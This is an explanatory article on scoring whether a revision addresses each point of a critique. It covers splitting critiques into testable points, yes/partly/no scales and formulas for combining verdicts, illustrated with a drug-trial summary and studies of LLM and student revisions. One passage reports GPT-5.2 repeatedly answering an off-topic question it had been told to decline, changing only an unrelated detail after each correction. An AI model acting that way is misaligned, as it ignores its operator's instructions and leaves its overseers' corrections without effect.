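# Scoring whether a revision addressed each point of a critique

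## What it means for a revision to address a critique

A critique is a set of written comments asking for changes to a first version of something, usually a text, a piece of code or a language model's answer. Some comments state the request openly ("cut the opening to two sentences") and others only imply it ("the opening drags"). The revision is the new version produced after the critique. A person or a language model can write the first version, the critique or the revision.

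A point is one request in a critique that a reader can judge separately from the others. A revision addresses a point when it satisfies that request, whatever else changed. Each point is scored separately because most critiques contain several requests and most revisions deal with only some of them, which makes it hard to give one answer for the whole critique. A rater is a person who compares the two versions and decides whether the revision satisfies each request, and a judge is a language model that does the same job. Raters and judges give each point a verdict, such as yes, partly or no, and these verdicts can be combined into a single adherence score for the critique.

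### A worked example: the drug-trial summary

Suppose someone writes a short summary of a drug trial for the general public, and a critic makes five points about the draft. The writer then revises it.

| The critic's point | In the revision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Give the number of patients | The number is there | Yes |
| Replace "cures" everywhere with what the trial showed | "Cures" is gone from one of the two places | Partly |
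| Explain "placebo-controlled" | A new heading, "What placebo-controlled means", with no explanation under it | No |
| Cut the five-sentence opening to two | The opening has three sentences | Partly |
| Make the tone less promotional | The tone is softer | Yes, but open to dispute |

Two raters will hardly disagree about whether the summary gives the number of patients. The critic asked the writer to remove "cures" everywhere, so leaving one in only partly addresses the point, because readers are still told something the trial did not show. The opening is also only partly fixed, since it is shorter than before but still longer than the critic asked for.

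The critic asked for an explanation of "placebo-controlled", but the writer only added a heading that repeats the term. The revised summary never tells readers that some of the patients in such a trial receive a dummy treatment so that researchers can compare the drug with it. An empty heading like this can mislead judges because it is a visible change in the critic's own words, but the revision does not address the point because the explanation is still missing.

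The verdict on tone is the least certain because the request for a "less promotional" summary doesn't specify how much the tone should change. A rater who takes the request literally could reasonably count any softening as addressing it. Another rater, who thinks the critic wanted a neutral summary and finds that the revised one still reads like an advertisement, could reasonably answer "partly."

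### Four questions that are easy to confuse

When people ask whether a writer "took the feedback on board", they may be asking whether the text changed, whether it changed because of the critique, whether it now satisfies the request, or whether it is better overall. Scoring whether a revision addressed a critique means judging whether the revised text satisfies the request. The other questions are also worth asking, but the answer to any one of the four is weak evidence about the rest.

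Change is the easiest to establish, since a program can compare the two versions. If they are identical, the revision has not addressed the critique. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models several attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure, and found that 48% of the revised programs from one model, Qwen3 Coder Flash, were exact copies of the code that had just failed. When the text does change, the change may have nothing to do with the point. In another of their tasks, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs and was instructed to decline questions on other subjects. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, GPT-5.2 answered, and was then told that it should have declined. In each revision it still argued that painting matters and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. Nobody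 had criticised the choice of side job, and all five attempts failed because the model answered the question instead of declining it.

A critic's point can also prompt a change that doesn't do what the critic asked. The writer of the drug-trial summary, for example, would have had no reason to add the empty heading without the critic's third point. In *Annotation and Classification of Evidence and Reasoning Revisions in Argumentative Writing* (2021), Afrin, Wang and colleagues studied 143 essays by American fifth and sixth graders who had received automated feedback such as "Use more evidence from the article". One pupil added a sentence saying that malaria makes adults sick and kills children, which the fifth sentence of the new draft already said. Across the essays, the number of changes to evidence did not correlate significantly with how far the essay improved in line with the feedback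 (r = 0.15), but the number of relevant pieces of evidence added did. Counting edits is therefore a poor way to judge whether a revision addressed a point, even when the edits fall in the right part of the text.

In *PARASTUDENT*, Niousha, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) study students who revise Python code after feedback from an AI tutor. For each sentence of the feedback, one label records whether it motivated the student's next edit. If it did, a separate label records whether the edit fixed or improved the issue. The labels can therefore identify a student who takes up a suggestion but applies it wrongly, which is common among beginners and would not show in a record of changes alone.

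A revision can also satisfy a request that had no influence on it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took answers from a strong model and had another model plant one fault in each, for instance by dropping a condition from a database command so that it deletes all users instead of the inactive ones. They then had two models revise each faulty answer twice, once with feedback that explained how to fix the fault and once without feedback. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the faults with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the smaller model fixed 77.9% and 42.7%. Crediting the feedback with every repaired fault would therefore greatly overstate its effect, especially for the larger model. To learn whether a point caused a change, one has to see what the same reviser does without the point, because comparing the original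 with the revision cannot show this.

If the patient number was already in a footnote that the critic overlooked, and it is still there in the revision, whether the revision addressed the point depends on the scoring rule. Yen and colleagues count a request as satisfied when the earlier attempt already met it and the new one still does. Niousha and colleagues use a scheme in which the second label stays blank unless the feedback motivated the edit, so a request that the student met for some other reason earns no credit. The first rule suits checking whether the text now satisfies the request, and the second suits studying how learners use feedback.

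Finally, a revision can satisfy the request and still be worse than what it replaced. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five research agents, which are systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Each agent wrote a report, received feedback naming something the report lacked, and revised it. The agents supplied the missing item in over 90% of cases. But on average, the same revisions covered 31% of the items that the first report had covered less well or dropped them entirely, and for four of the five agents the report as a whole covered less than before. For OpenAI's agent, the share of cited claims that their sources supported also fell by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the set of questions. The paper reports separate rates for the requested edits and the damage, and the first rate alone would not show the damage.

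A revision can address a point and still make the text worse, either because it damages something else or because the critic was wrong. If someone had told the writer of the drug-trial summary to say "cures" more often, a revision that complied would have addressed the point and misled more readers. "Addressed" means only that the revision did what the critique asked. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) instruct their judge to score how well a revision follows a critique, and tell it that a weak text may still follow the critique well.

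### Why one overall rating cannot answer the question

Asking raters which version is better, or having them rate both and taking the difference, doesn't show which points of the critique the revision addressed. In the drug-trial example, most readers would probably prefer the revision, which has the patient number, a shorter opening and a calmer tone. But it still contains "cures" and an unexplained term, and we couldn't tell that from their preference. Another revision might fix only those two problems and receive the same rating.

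Even a competent rater may not prefer the revision that fixes an important fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this with a strong language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the rater. They selected cases in which the revision made with feedback had repaired a planted fault and the revision made without it had not, then asked Gemini which answer was better. For the larger revising model, Gemini chose the repaired answer in 54.6% of 205 such cases. In the rest, it preferred the faulty answer or called a tie. When complaints from real users replaced the planted faults, it chose the answer that addressed the complaint in only 34% of 215 cases.

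The 34% needs caution because a model decided which answers dealt with the complaint, and its decisions agreed poorly with those of people who checked a sample of real complaints. Kappa was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The 54.6% is more reliable, since kappa for the planted faults was 0.81. Overall comparisons don't always fail. When the answers came from the smaller revising model, the comparing model found the repaired one in 80.9% of the planted cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the difference to ability, because faults that defeated the small model were still easy for the comparing model to see, while faults that defeated the larger one were often hard for it too. An overall comparison therefore works when the rater would have spotted the problem unprompted. A question about one point doesn't depend on that, since it tells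 the rater what to look for.

Ratings also rise for reasons unrelated to the critique. Kim and colleagues had one model, Qwen3-8B, revise the same written answers under four conditions and measured the average gain in quality from a starting score of 72.33.

| What the reviser received | Average gain |
|---|---|
| No critique, only a request to improve the answer | +0.97 |
| A generic critique, the same for every answer | +1.01 |
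| A critique written for a different answer | +0.55 |
| The critique written for this answer | +2.78 |

A critique of the answer itself clearly helps, but about a third of the gain would have come from a second attempt with no critique. Even a critique of some other text left the answers slightly better on average. A revision can therefore be rated higher than the original even if the reviser ignored every point of the critique.

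### Who needs such scores

People who compare models need a score for each point of the critique because a model that writes good first drafts may be poor at acting on feedback. Yen and colleagues examined 842 revisions and found that 22% satisfied none of the requests in the feedback, 34% satisfied some at least partly, and 44% satisfied all of them. A language model assigned the labels, and a second model agreed on 80% of a sample. A pass rate alone would not have distinguished a model that ignored its feedback from one that met every request but broke something else.

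Training models on critiques requires deciding which critiques to reward. If a critic model is rewarded whenever the revised text is better, it is also rewarded when a capable reviser improves the text despite irrelevant advice. Rewarding critiques for looking good can favor requests that the reviser cannot carry out. In one case from Kim and colleagues, a larger critic model's critique of a martial-arts story was rated above a smaller model's (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but it asked for a coordinated redesign of symbols, motives and ending that was beyond the reviser. The reviser's adherence was 3.50, against 8.75 for the smaller model's more modest requests. Kim and colleagues responded with a reward that also depends on whether the reviser followed the critique and whether the part it concerned improved.

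Researchers also use the scores to learn whether feedback gets used at all. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 22,000 comments that automated reviewers had left on code in 178 software projects and checked whether programmers had addressed each one. Makers of reviewing tools can use the results to tell which advice programmers act on and which they ignore.

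## Turning a critique into a list of points to score

Scoring each point requires a list of points, which critics rarely supply. They write paragraphs that mix requests with praise, background and half-stated complaints. Turning those paragraphs into a list involves choices that can change the final score, even for the same revision.

### A procedure, worked on a short critique

Suppose another reader sends the writer of the drug-trial summary these comments:

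> I have no medical training, and I found the layout very clear. Say how long the trial lasted and who paid for it. Did anyone have side effects? The ending feels weak. Readers also need to know where the money came from.

The first step is to mark every request, including those that the critic only implies. The critic asks "Did anyone have side effects?" because the summary doesn't say, so the question counts as a request to add that information. "Is this the trial that was on the news?" would not count, because a reply to the critic would settle it without changing the summary. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) makes the same distinction in its instructions to a model that splits up peer reviews, which are experts' comments on a research paper. Under those instructions, a question is criticism if it implies a gap in the paper and neutral if it only seeks information.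 The model never sees the paper, so it has to list what the reviewer asked for without deciding whether the reviewer was right.

The next step is to split compound requests. The second sentence of the critique contains two, since a revision could give the length of the trial but leave out who paid. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which describes a way to generate grading criteria, calls a criterion atomic if it contains exactly one requirement that can fail independently. Each part must also be necessary to the original request, so that a revision satisfies the request only if it satisfies every part. The request in the first critique to replace "cures" everywhere can stay a single point, because it is the same change in two places.

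The next step is to merge duplicates. The last sentence of the critique repeats the request about funding in other words. A good check is the "remove-one test", which *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies to rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. An item is redundant if removing it changes only how the marks are distributed and everything still gets checked. Related points can still be separate. If the critic had also asked whether the funder makes the drug, a revision could name the funder without answering that question.

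Praise and background don't belong on the list of points to score, but raters should still be able to see them. The critic's lack of medical training isn't a request, though it suggests that the side effects should be in plain words. Sorting comments this way takes more judgment than one might expect. For *ReviewMap* (2026), five people and several language models labelled the purpose of each of 470 peer-review comments. Agreement between individual people and panels of models was moderate, averaging 0.57 for models with downloadable weights and 0.59 for leading commercial ones.

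Finally, write a test for each point that states what the revision must contain.

| The critic's words | Test of the revision |
|---|---|
| "how long the trial lasted" | Says that the trial lasted 18 months |
| "who paid for it", "where the money came from" | Says that the drug's manufacturer paid for the trial |
| "Did anyone have side effects?" | Says whether patients who took the drug had side effects |
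| "The ending feels weak" | None yet, because the critic doesn't say what would make it stronger |

### Writing a test that matches the request

The first test includes the answer, 18 months, because a revision that gave the wrong number would still pass "says how long the trial lasted." *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a set of 820 reasoning problems for language models, has the same rule for the experts who write its criteria. It lists "Calculates the length of side AB" as a bad criterion and "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" as a good one. A rater can apply the second without looking anything up.

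Another of their rules needs more care with a critique. They replace "clearly formatted to be easy to read" with "Uses a bullet-point list", which is easier to check. But if a critic asked only for a more readable page, a revision with shorter paragraphs would satisfy the critic and still fail the bullet-point test. Aich and colleagues call this fault rigidity, meaning that the criterion is stricter or narrower than the task requires. They also warn against criteria that a writer can satisfy by inflating some surface feature. For example, if the only test were whether a heading contained the term "placebo-controlled", the empty heading in the first revision of the drug-trial summary would pass.

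*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared several checklists on the same set of reports and showed how much the content of the tests matters. Hand-written checks passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports, depending on the judging model, while model-generated checks passed between 0% and 4.2%. Shortening the generated list to its first four checks raised the pass rate only to 20.8%. Judges given no checks passed every correct report, but they also passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed a finding. These were general reports, not revisions, but the risk is the same when a model writes tests from a critique. Someone should compare each test with the critic's own words and remove whatever the critic didn't ask for.

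A second model cannot yet safely replace that person. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in expert-written rubrics and asked a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to name the fault in each rubric or say it had none. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. It also missed all 60 cases where a criterion required a factual check but included nothing for the rater to check against. Writing "18 months" into the test avoids this fault.

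### How finely to split

Suppose the writer states in the next revision that the trial lasted 18 months and that some patients had headaches, but doesn't mention who paid for the trial. If we leave the ending aside and score each point only yes or no, the same revision can earn three different scores.

| How the rater splits the critique | Points addressed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Length and funding together; side effects | 1 of 2 | 50% |
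| Length; funding; side effects | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Length; funding; type of side effect; number of patients affected; severity | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The second list matches the critique best. The first doesn't show that the writer dealt with half of the compound request. The third penalises the writer for omitting details the critic never asked for, since the critic asked only whether anyone had side effects.

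Splitting a request into points changes how much it counts, even when the split is correct. If every point has equal weight, a request with three parts has three times the influence of a request with one. It helps to record which request each point came from, so the scorer can also calculate the score by request.

Splitting a compound request correctly does not change whether a revision addressed everything, because the request is satisfied only when all its parts are. But more points give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of satisfied points, and its errors are independent, a revision that satisfies every point passes 95% of the time with one point, 77% with five and 60% with ten.

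Results from a related task, choosing the better of two answers, give some support to fine splitting. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a model write criteria after reading eight sample answers. Their method splits any criterion that more than two of the answers satisfy, removes overlapping criteria and gives less weight to correlated ones. GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time without criteria and 73.3% with these. It reached 66.8% with criteria that a model wrote from sample answers without splitting, removing or reweighting any, so splitting can account for only part of the gain. With criteria written from the task alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%.

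Shen and colleagues also have a different aim. They split a criterion that most answers satisfy because it doesn't help them choose between answers. In scoring a revision, a point that every writer addresses still counts because the critic made it, and there is no reason to split it until a writer fails to address it.

Average relevance, one measure of checklist quality, rose when Aich and colleagues merged pairs of criteria, because each merged item related to more of the task. Choosing checklists by average relevance will therefore tend to favour compound points, which are the ones that need splitting.

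### When the checklist comes first

Researchers can avoid extracting points by starting with a checklist and writing the critique from the items that the first version fails. The clearest example is *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, November 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of yes/no questions, with 9.9 on average and 23 at most.

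Some checklists came from the institutions that set the problems. For most problems, Lee and colleagues had three language models draft the checklist from the question and a reference answer, then revised it by hand. Their instructions called for questions about specific elements and ruled out questions about clarity or fluency. They also had GPT-4.1 apply each checklist to the reference answer and dropped the 1.1% of items that the answer failed. Experts with doctorates then examined the 854 items for 100 problems and judged 821 (96.1%) appropriate. The share ranged from 89.1% in engineering to 100% in chemistry.

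The filter is weaker than the low removal rate suggests, because most of the items were derived from the reference answer, which is therefore likely to satisfy them. The filter cannot detect an item that a different but equally good answer would fail. The experts' check is better evidence about such items, but the experts judged whether items were appropriate, and an appropriate item can still be compound. For example, one statistics item requires the correct true-or-false verdict on each of six statements, so an answer with five correct verdicts gets the same failing score as an answer with none.

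In the test, a model answers the problem and GPT-4.1 marks each item yes or no. A program then turns every failed item into feedback by changing "Does the response…?" to "The response should…". The model revises its answer, and the cycle repeats for a total of four revisions. For comparison, Lee and colleagues also asked models to improve their answers with no feedback. The table gives the share of problems on which an answer met every item.

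| Model | First answer | After one revision with feedback | After four with feedback | After four without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 81.7% | 98.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 64.8% | 79.0% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 15.9% | 30.1% | 1.0% |

The larger models of 2025 could nearly always carry out a request for a specific change, but hardly improved without one. Much of the difficulty was finding what was wrong. When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the whole checklist, but not which items it had failed, it met every item on 75.8% of problems after four revisions. In another test, models that received feedback on only half of the items fixed most of what the feedback mentioned and struggled with the rest.

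These results also show that two summaries of the same verdicts can differ widely. After one revision with feedback, Llama 3.1 70B met an average of 83.4% of the items per problem but met every item on only 43.2% of problems. If failures were independent and every checklist had ten items, only about 16% of answers would have met every item. Failures must therefore have been concentrated in certain problems, which an average over all items would not show.

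This route greatly helps with scoring revisions because nobody has to argue about what the points are. *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, the study of research agents described earlier, took a similar approach. The drawback is that the feedback is unusually clean. Each request in the benchmark is explicit and tied to a known good answer, and the feedback contains no praise, hints or mistaken complaints. A model that addresses 98% of such requests may do much worse with a colleague's hurried comments.

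### When the critique comes first

With a real critique, the list of points is an estimate. A point missing from the list isn't scored, so if a rater overlooked the request about funding, the revision with the headaches would score two out of two instead of two out of three. Implied and vague requests are the easiest to overlook, and probably also the easiest for a writer to neglect, so missing points will tend to make scores too high. An invented point tends to make scores too low, because the writer had no reason to address it.

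People differ a good deal when they mark points independently. In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) had six AI researchers highlight weaknesses in the same five peer reviews. The overlap between pairs of annotators averaged 52.4 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both missed and extra passages. Disagreement is probably lower for most critiques, because these annotators were to mark only weaknesses that dispute a specific claim in the paper, so they had to agree on what qualified as well as on where each passage began and ended. Still, one person's list is clearly not a reliable reference, though five reviews are too few to show how unreliable it is.

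Models can look much better at extracting points when people check the model's list against the source text than when people write their own list for comparison. In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), GPT-4 extracted the comments from 639 pieces of feedback on scientific papers, and two people compared its lists with the originals. 97.7% of the extracted comments were correct, and GPT-4 had found 96.0% of the comments it should have. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) used the stricter check, comparing the model's list with one written by people, on the related task of finding claims in social-media posts. About 88% of the model's claims were correct, but in one sample it had found only 190 of the 338 claims on the human list (56%), even counting partial matches.

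Claims in a mass of posts are surely harder to collect than comments in a review, but the method of checking may also explain part of the gap. A person who has just read a plausible list is less likely to notice what is missing from it. To measure how many points a model misses, people should therefore list the points in a sample of critiques before they see the model's list.

Merging duplicate points also needs checking. When GPT-4 judged which comments in two reviews made the same point, only 77.7% of its matches were correct, and a wrong match deletes a real request from the list. A sensible approach is to divide the work as *FactReview* (2026) does when listing the claims in scientific papers. A model proposes the entries, and people remove invalid ones, merge duplicates and add missing ones.

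### Points that are unclear, open or invalid

It helps to label the points that remain difficult as unclear, open, or invalid. A point is unclear if nobody can tell what change would satisfy it, open if it has several reasonable readings, and invalid if it rests on a mistake or asks for something impossible.

"The ending feels weak" is unclear more because it is vague than because it lacks an explicit request. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) grades review comments on a five-level scale of how easily authors can act on them, and it ranks an implied request with a concrete remedy above an explicit request with a vague one. By that standard, "Did anyone have side effects?" is more useful than "Make the ending stronger."

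If the critic is available, the best remedy is to ask them what they meant. Having a model rewrite the point more precisely is risky. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure in which a model edited the criteria that caused the most disagreement among five model judges, without using any human verdicts. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. If a model turned the complaint about the ending into "ends with one clear message for patients", raters might well give unanimous verdicts on something the critic never had in mind.

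When a point can be read in more than one way, such as the first critique's request for a "less promotional" tone, the scorer can write a test for each reading. Reporting the result of each test is more informative than choosing one reading without saying so.

Invalid points are often easy to score, because a revision that follows a mistaken critic has still addressed the point. Labeling a point invalid keeps a writer's justified refusal from looking like neglect, but it is hard to decide which points should get the label. For *ReviewScore* (2025), people judged whether 657 points from peer reviews were misinformed. Three annotators worked independently at first, and they could search the web and read the discussion between authors and reviewers. Ou and colleagues asked their annotators how well founded and how subjective each weakness was. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale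 as kappa, was only 0.13 and 0.18 for the two questions. With agreement that low, deleting every point that one person considers invalid would make the score depend heavily on who that person was.

Raters should settle the labels and tests before anyone sees the revision, because the revision can influence how they interpret the critique. For example, if the writer has added a closing sentence that tells patients to consult their doctor, raters can easily assume that a complaint about the ending was asking for that sentence. If the ending is unchanged, they may instead decide that the complaint was too vague to count.

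The report should then give the score both with and without the labelled points, since the two can differ a lot. In the code-review study by Sun and colleagues, programmers addressed 60% of all comments from human reviewers, but about 75% of those that contained a specific suggestion, because a fifth of the comments gave them nothing definite to do.

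## Choosing the answer scale and combining the verdicts

Raters who have a list of points also need a fixed set of answers. The verdicts on the drug-trial summary were yes, partly and no, but a rater could instead have answered only yes or no, given each point a number, or answered two yes/no questions about each point. The choice matters because a formula for combining the verdicts can't recover a distinction the rater didn't record.

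### Single-answer scales

A yes/no scale suits points such as a request for the number of patients, which is either in the summary or not. Raters have only one boundary to draw, and the result is easy to explain as the share of requests the revision satisfied. Lee and colleagues use this scale for their checklists.

A yes/no scale can't record partial fixes. A revision that removes "cures" from one of two places gets the same "no" as a revision that leaves both. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) met this problem while building *IF-RewardBench*, a test for models that judge whether answers follow instructions. People marked each requirement as followed or not, and the marks determined which of two answers was better. Sometimes both answers broke a requirement, but the one ranked lower had broken it less badly. The marks didn't record how badly a requirement was broken, so annotators removed such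 pairs. Someone scoring a revision can't leave out difficult points, because every point needs a verdict.

With a scale of yes, partly and no, a rater can record the revision with the leftover "cures" as progress. But this scale adds a second boundary, and raters who agree on what counts as a complete fix may still disagree on where a partial one begins.

A longer numeric scale, such as 0 to 5, allows finer distinctions. It suits requests about degree, such as the one for a less promotional tone, provided raters know what a 3 means. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes an attempt to define every step of a five-point scale. For some criteria, the steps were so fine that even experts had trouble scoring answers accurately, so the team used a yes/no scale for those. A count can sometimes replace the scale. The critic wanted the opening cut from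 five sentences to two, and the writer cut it to three, so "removed two of the three sentences" is more exact than any rating.

The range of the scale also matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six tasks, none of them about revisions. The average human score agreed most with the average model score on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, although the best scale varied by task. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range and not the number of steps. On the more subjective tasks, the same model could rate the same items differently when only the scale changed. Scores from studies with different scales are therefore hard to compare, even when converted to percentages.

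### Asking two questions about each point

*PARASTUDENT* replaces the single verdict with two yes/no labels. The judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether a given sentence of the feedback prompted the edit and, if so, whether the edit succeeded. It sees the code before and after the edit, a list of the lines added and removed, and the full feedback, and it must write out its reasons before each answer.

A yes/no verdict doesn't distinguish advice the writer ignored from advice the writer tried to follow but got wrong. In the drug-trial summary, the empty heading about placebo-controlled trials is a failed attempt, but it gets the same "no" as leaving the term alone would have. The two cases need different remedies, because a writer who tried and failed may need a clearer request, while one who ignored the point may disagree with it.

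Results from a programming course at Berkeley show why the distinction is useful. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applied the two questions to 10,235 code submissions from the course, which used one AI tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. The newer tutor first identified likely misconceptions from a list the instructors had written, then aimed its feedback at them. The table gives the results for two of the five assignments, with shares averaged over feedback messages.

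| Assignment and tutor | Sentences that prompted an edit | Of those, applied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1, older tutor | 67.3% | 26.3% |
| 1, newer tutor | 82.5% | 56.0% |
| 4, older tutor | 73.8% | 60.2% |
| 4, newer tutor | 86.3% | 55.6% |

On the fourth assignment, students acted on more of the newer tutor's advice but applied a smaller share of it correctly. A single score would have blended the two effects. The comparison between tutors is less certain than it looks, because different students took the course each year.

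As Niousha and colleagues acknowledge, an edit can match a piece of advice that did not cause it. The success rate also excludes sentences the student ignored. A student who acts on one sentence out of ten and gets it right has a success rate of 100%, so the rate means little unless it is reported with the share of sentences acted on. For a single message, multiplying the two rates gives the share of all its sentences that led to a successful edit, here 10%.

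*PARASTUDENT* also counts an edit as a "success" even if it only improves the issue, so removing one of two uses of "cures" would pass. Assuming the critique prompted all five changes to the drug-trial summary, four succeeded by this standard, but only two requests were fully met. Anyone who needs to know whether the work is finished should ask whether the edit fully met the request, or allow "partly" as an answer to the success question.

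### Defining "partly"

The drug-trial verdicts already use "partly" in two senses, for removing "cures" from only some of the places and for shortening the opening by less than the critic asked. It could also describe a correct but incomplete fix, such as explaining that a placebo-controlled trial compares two groups of patients but not what the second group receives. Raters may also be tempted to use "partly" when they are unsure, but doubt belongs in a separate note because it describes the rater, not the revision.

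Without a written definition of "partly", two careful raters can agree on every fact about a revision and still give it different scores. If one rater uses "partly" only when the writer fixed some places and missed others, that rater would give the three-sentence opening a "no". Another rater might use it for any visible start on a fix, and so give the empty heading a "partly". If each "partly" earns half a point, the first rater's score for the summary is 0.50 and the second's is 0.70.

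Judges need the definition as much as people do. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen and colleagues tell their judge to give a report 0.5 if it "partially satisfies" a criterion, which leaves the judge to decide what that means. A more useful instruction would be:

> The answer is "partly" if the revision brings the text closer to what the point asks for and you can name what is still missing. The answer is "no" if the revision serves a reader no better than the original did.

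The leftover "cures" and the three-sentence opening are then both "partly", and the empty heading is a "no". Some points need their own rule. If a critic asks the writer to remove patients' names to protect their privacy, a revision that leaves one name in should probably get a "no", because that patient is still exposed. If the verdict is often "partly" because the writer did only half of a request, it is better to split the point in two.

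### Five ways to combine the verdicts

Let *n* be the number of points in a critique, *Y* the number of "yes" verdicts and *P* the number of "partly" verdicts. In the drug-trial example, *n* is 5, *Y* is 2 (the patient number and the tone) and *P* is 2 ("cures" and the opening).

| Score | Formula | Drug-trial summary |
|---|---|---|
| Strict share | *Y* / *n* | 2 / 5 = 0.40 |
| Half credit | (*Y* + 0.5 × *P*) / *n* | 3 / 5 = 0.60 |
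| Lenient share | (*Y* + *P*) / *n* | 4 / 5 = 0.80 |
| Weighted mean | sum of (weight × credit) / sum of weights | 4 / 9 = 0.44, with the weights below |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if *Y* = *n*, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The same five verdicts can support a claim that the writer addressed 40% or 80% of the critique, depending on the formula used to combine them, so a score reported without its formula is close to meaningless.

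Half credit is always midway between the strict and lenient shares, so it adds nothing for a reader who has both. The difference between those shares is the share of points with a "partly" verdict, here 0.40. Half credit alone can't distinguish a revision that partly addresses two points from one that fully addresses the first and ignores the second, though the remaining work differs.

The formulas also respond to different disagreements. If the debatable verdict on tone changes from "yes" to "partly", the strict share falls to 0.20 and half credit to 0.50, while the lenient share stays at 0.80. If a rater accepts the empty heading as "partly", the strict share stays at 0.40 and the lenient share rises to 1.00. Half credit changes in both cases. The strict share is therefore safer when raters agree on what counts as finished but not on what counts as a start.

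A weighted mean lets important points count for more. Suppose "cures" and the missing explanation each have a weight of 3, because they affect what readers believe about the drug, and the other points have a weight of 1. With half credit for "partly", the points earn 1 for the patient number, 1.5 for "cures", 0 for the explanation, 0.5 for the opening and 1 for the tone. The total is 4 out of 9, or about 0.44. This is lower than the unweighted 0.60 because the writer did worse on the two points with the most weight. Raters should settle the weights, like the tests, before anyone sees the revision.

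Weights can also be negative. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores research reports on criteria weighted from −5 to 5. A negative criterion describes a fault, such as a false statement, and a report that contains the fault loses marks. The total is divided by the sum of the positive weights only, so a report that meets every positive criterion and has no faults scores 1, and a bad enough report can score below zero. When scoring a revision, it is better to keep penalties for new faults out of the adherence score. Otherwise, a writer who met every request but introduced an error could get the same score as one who skipped a request.

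Judges can also score negative criteria, which describe a fault, incorrectly. Chen and colleagues found that their judge sometimes gave a report a 1 for avoiding the fault, when a 1 was supposed to mean the fault was present, so they added a reminder to the prompt. Many critiques ask for something to be removed. The simplest protection is to word the test so that "yes" always means the writer did what the critic asked, as in "The summary no longer says 'cures' anywhere."

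All-or-nothing scoring makes sense when an unfinished revision is useless, for instance when an editor won't publish the summary until it addresses every point. However, this scoring doesn't measure progress. For critiques that mix essential and optional requests, a compromise is to require a "yes" on every essential point and report the strict share for the rest. Sharma and colleagues separate mandatory from optional criteria for a similar reason, since an overall score of 60% might reflect dangerous gaps or merely a lack of polish.

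Even with the formula stated, two revisions can get the same score while addressing different points. Wen and colleagues therefore call one answer better than another only if it does at least as well on every requirement and better on at least one, instead of ranking answers by their averages. The same rule works for two revisions of one draft, though it will often leave them unranked.

### Averaging over several critiques

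A study with many critiques can score each critique and average the scores, or pool all the points and compute one score, and the results can differ widely. Suppose one critique makes ten points, of which the revision addresses three, and another makes two, both of which the revision addresses. The strict shares are 0.30 and 1.00, so the average over critiques is 0.65. Pooling the points gives 5 out of 12, or 0.42.

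Averaging over critiques gives each critique the same influence and shows how well a typical one fares, whereas pooling all the requests gives more influence to long critiques. The gap between the two averages widens when writers do worse on long critiques, which seems likely if they run out of time or patience. Reporting both averages takes little extra work and lets readers check for this pattern.

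Niousha and colleagues average in two stages, first over the sentences of each feedback message and then over the messages a student received on a problem. Suppose a student acts on one of the four sentences in the first message and on both sentences in the second. The average over messages is (0.25 + 1.00) / 2, or about 0.63, although the student acted on three of the six sentences, or 0.50. The success rate leaves out any message that prompted no edit, and if no message prompted one, the student's work on that problem has no success rate.

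### How one study scores revised research reports

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen and colleagues use one scale with two formulas. Their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each criterion for a report as 0, 0.5 or 1. To measure how much a report covers, they take a weighted mean of the scores, including the half marks. To measure whether a revision incorporated a request for content, they count only a score of 1. They judge requests about format, such as adding a glossary, by comparing the two versions and deciding whether the agent followed the request. The paper describes this verdict as yes/no, although the prompt it prints also allows 0.5.

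| Research agent | Content requests incorporated | Format requests incorporated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 93.6% | 98.5% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 85.5% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 91.1% |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 94.3% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 94.9% |

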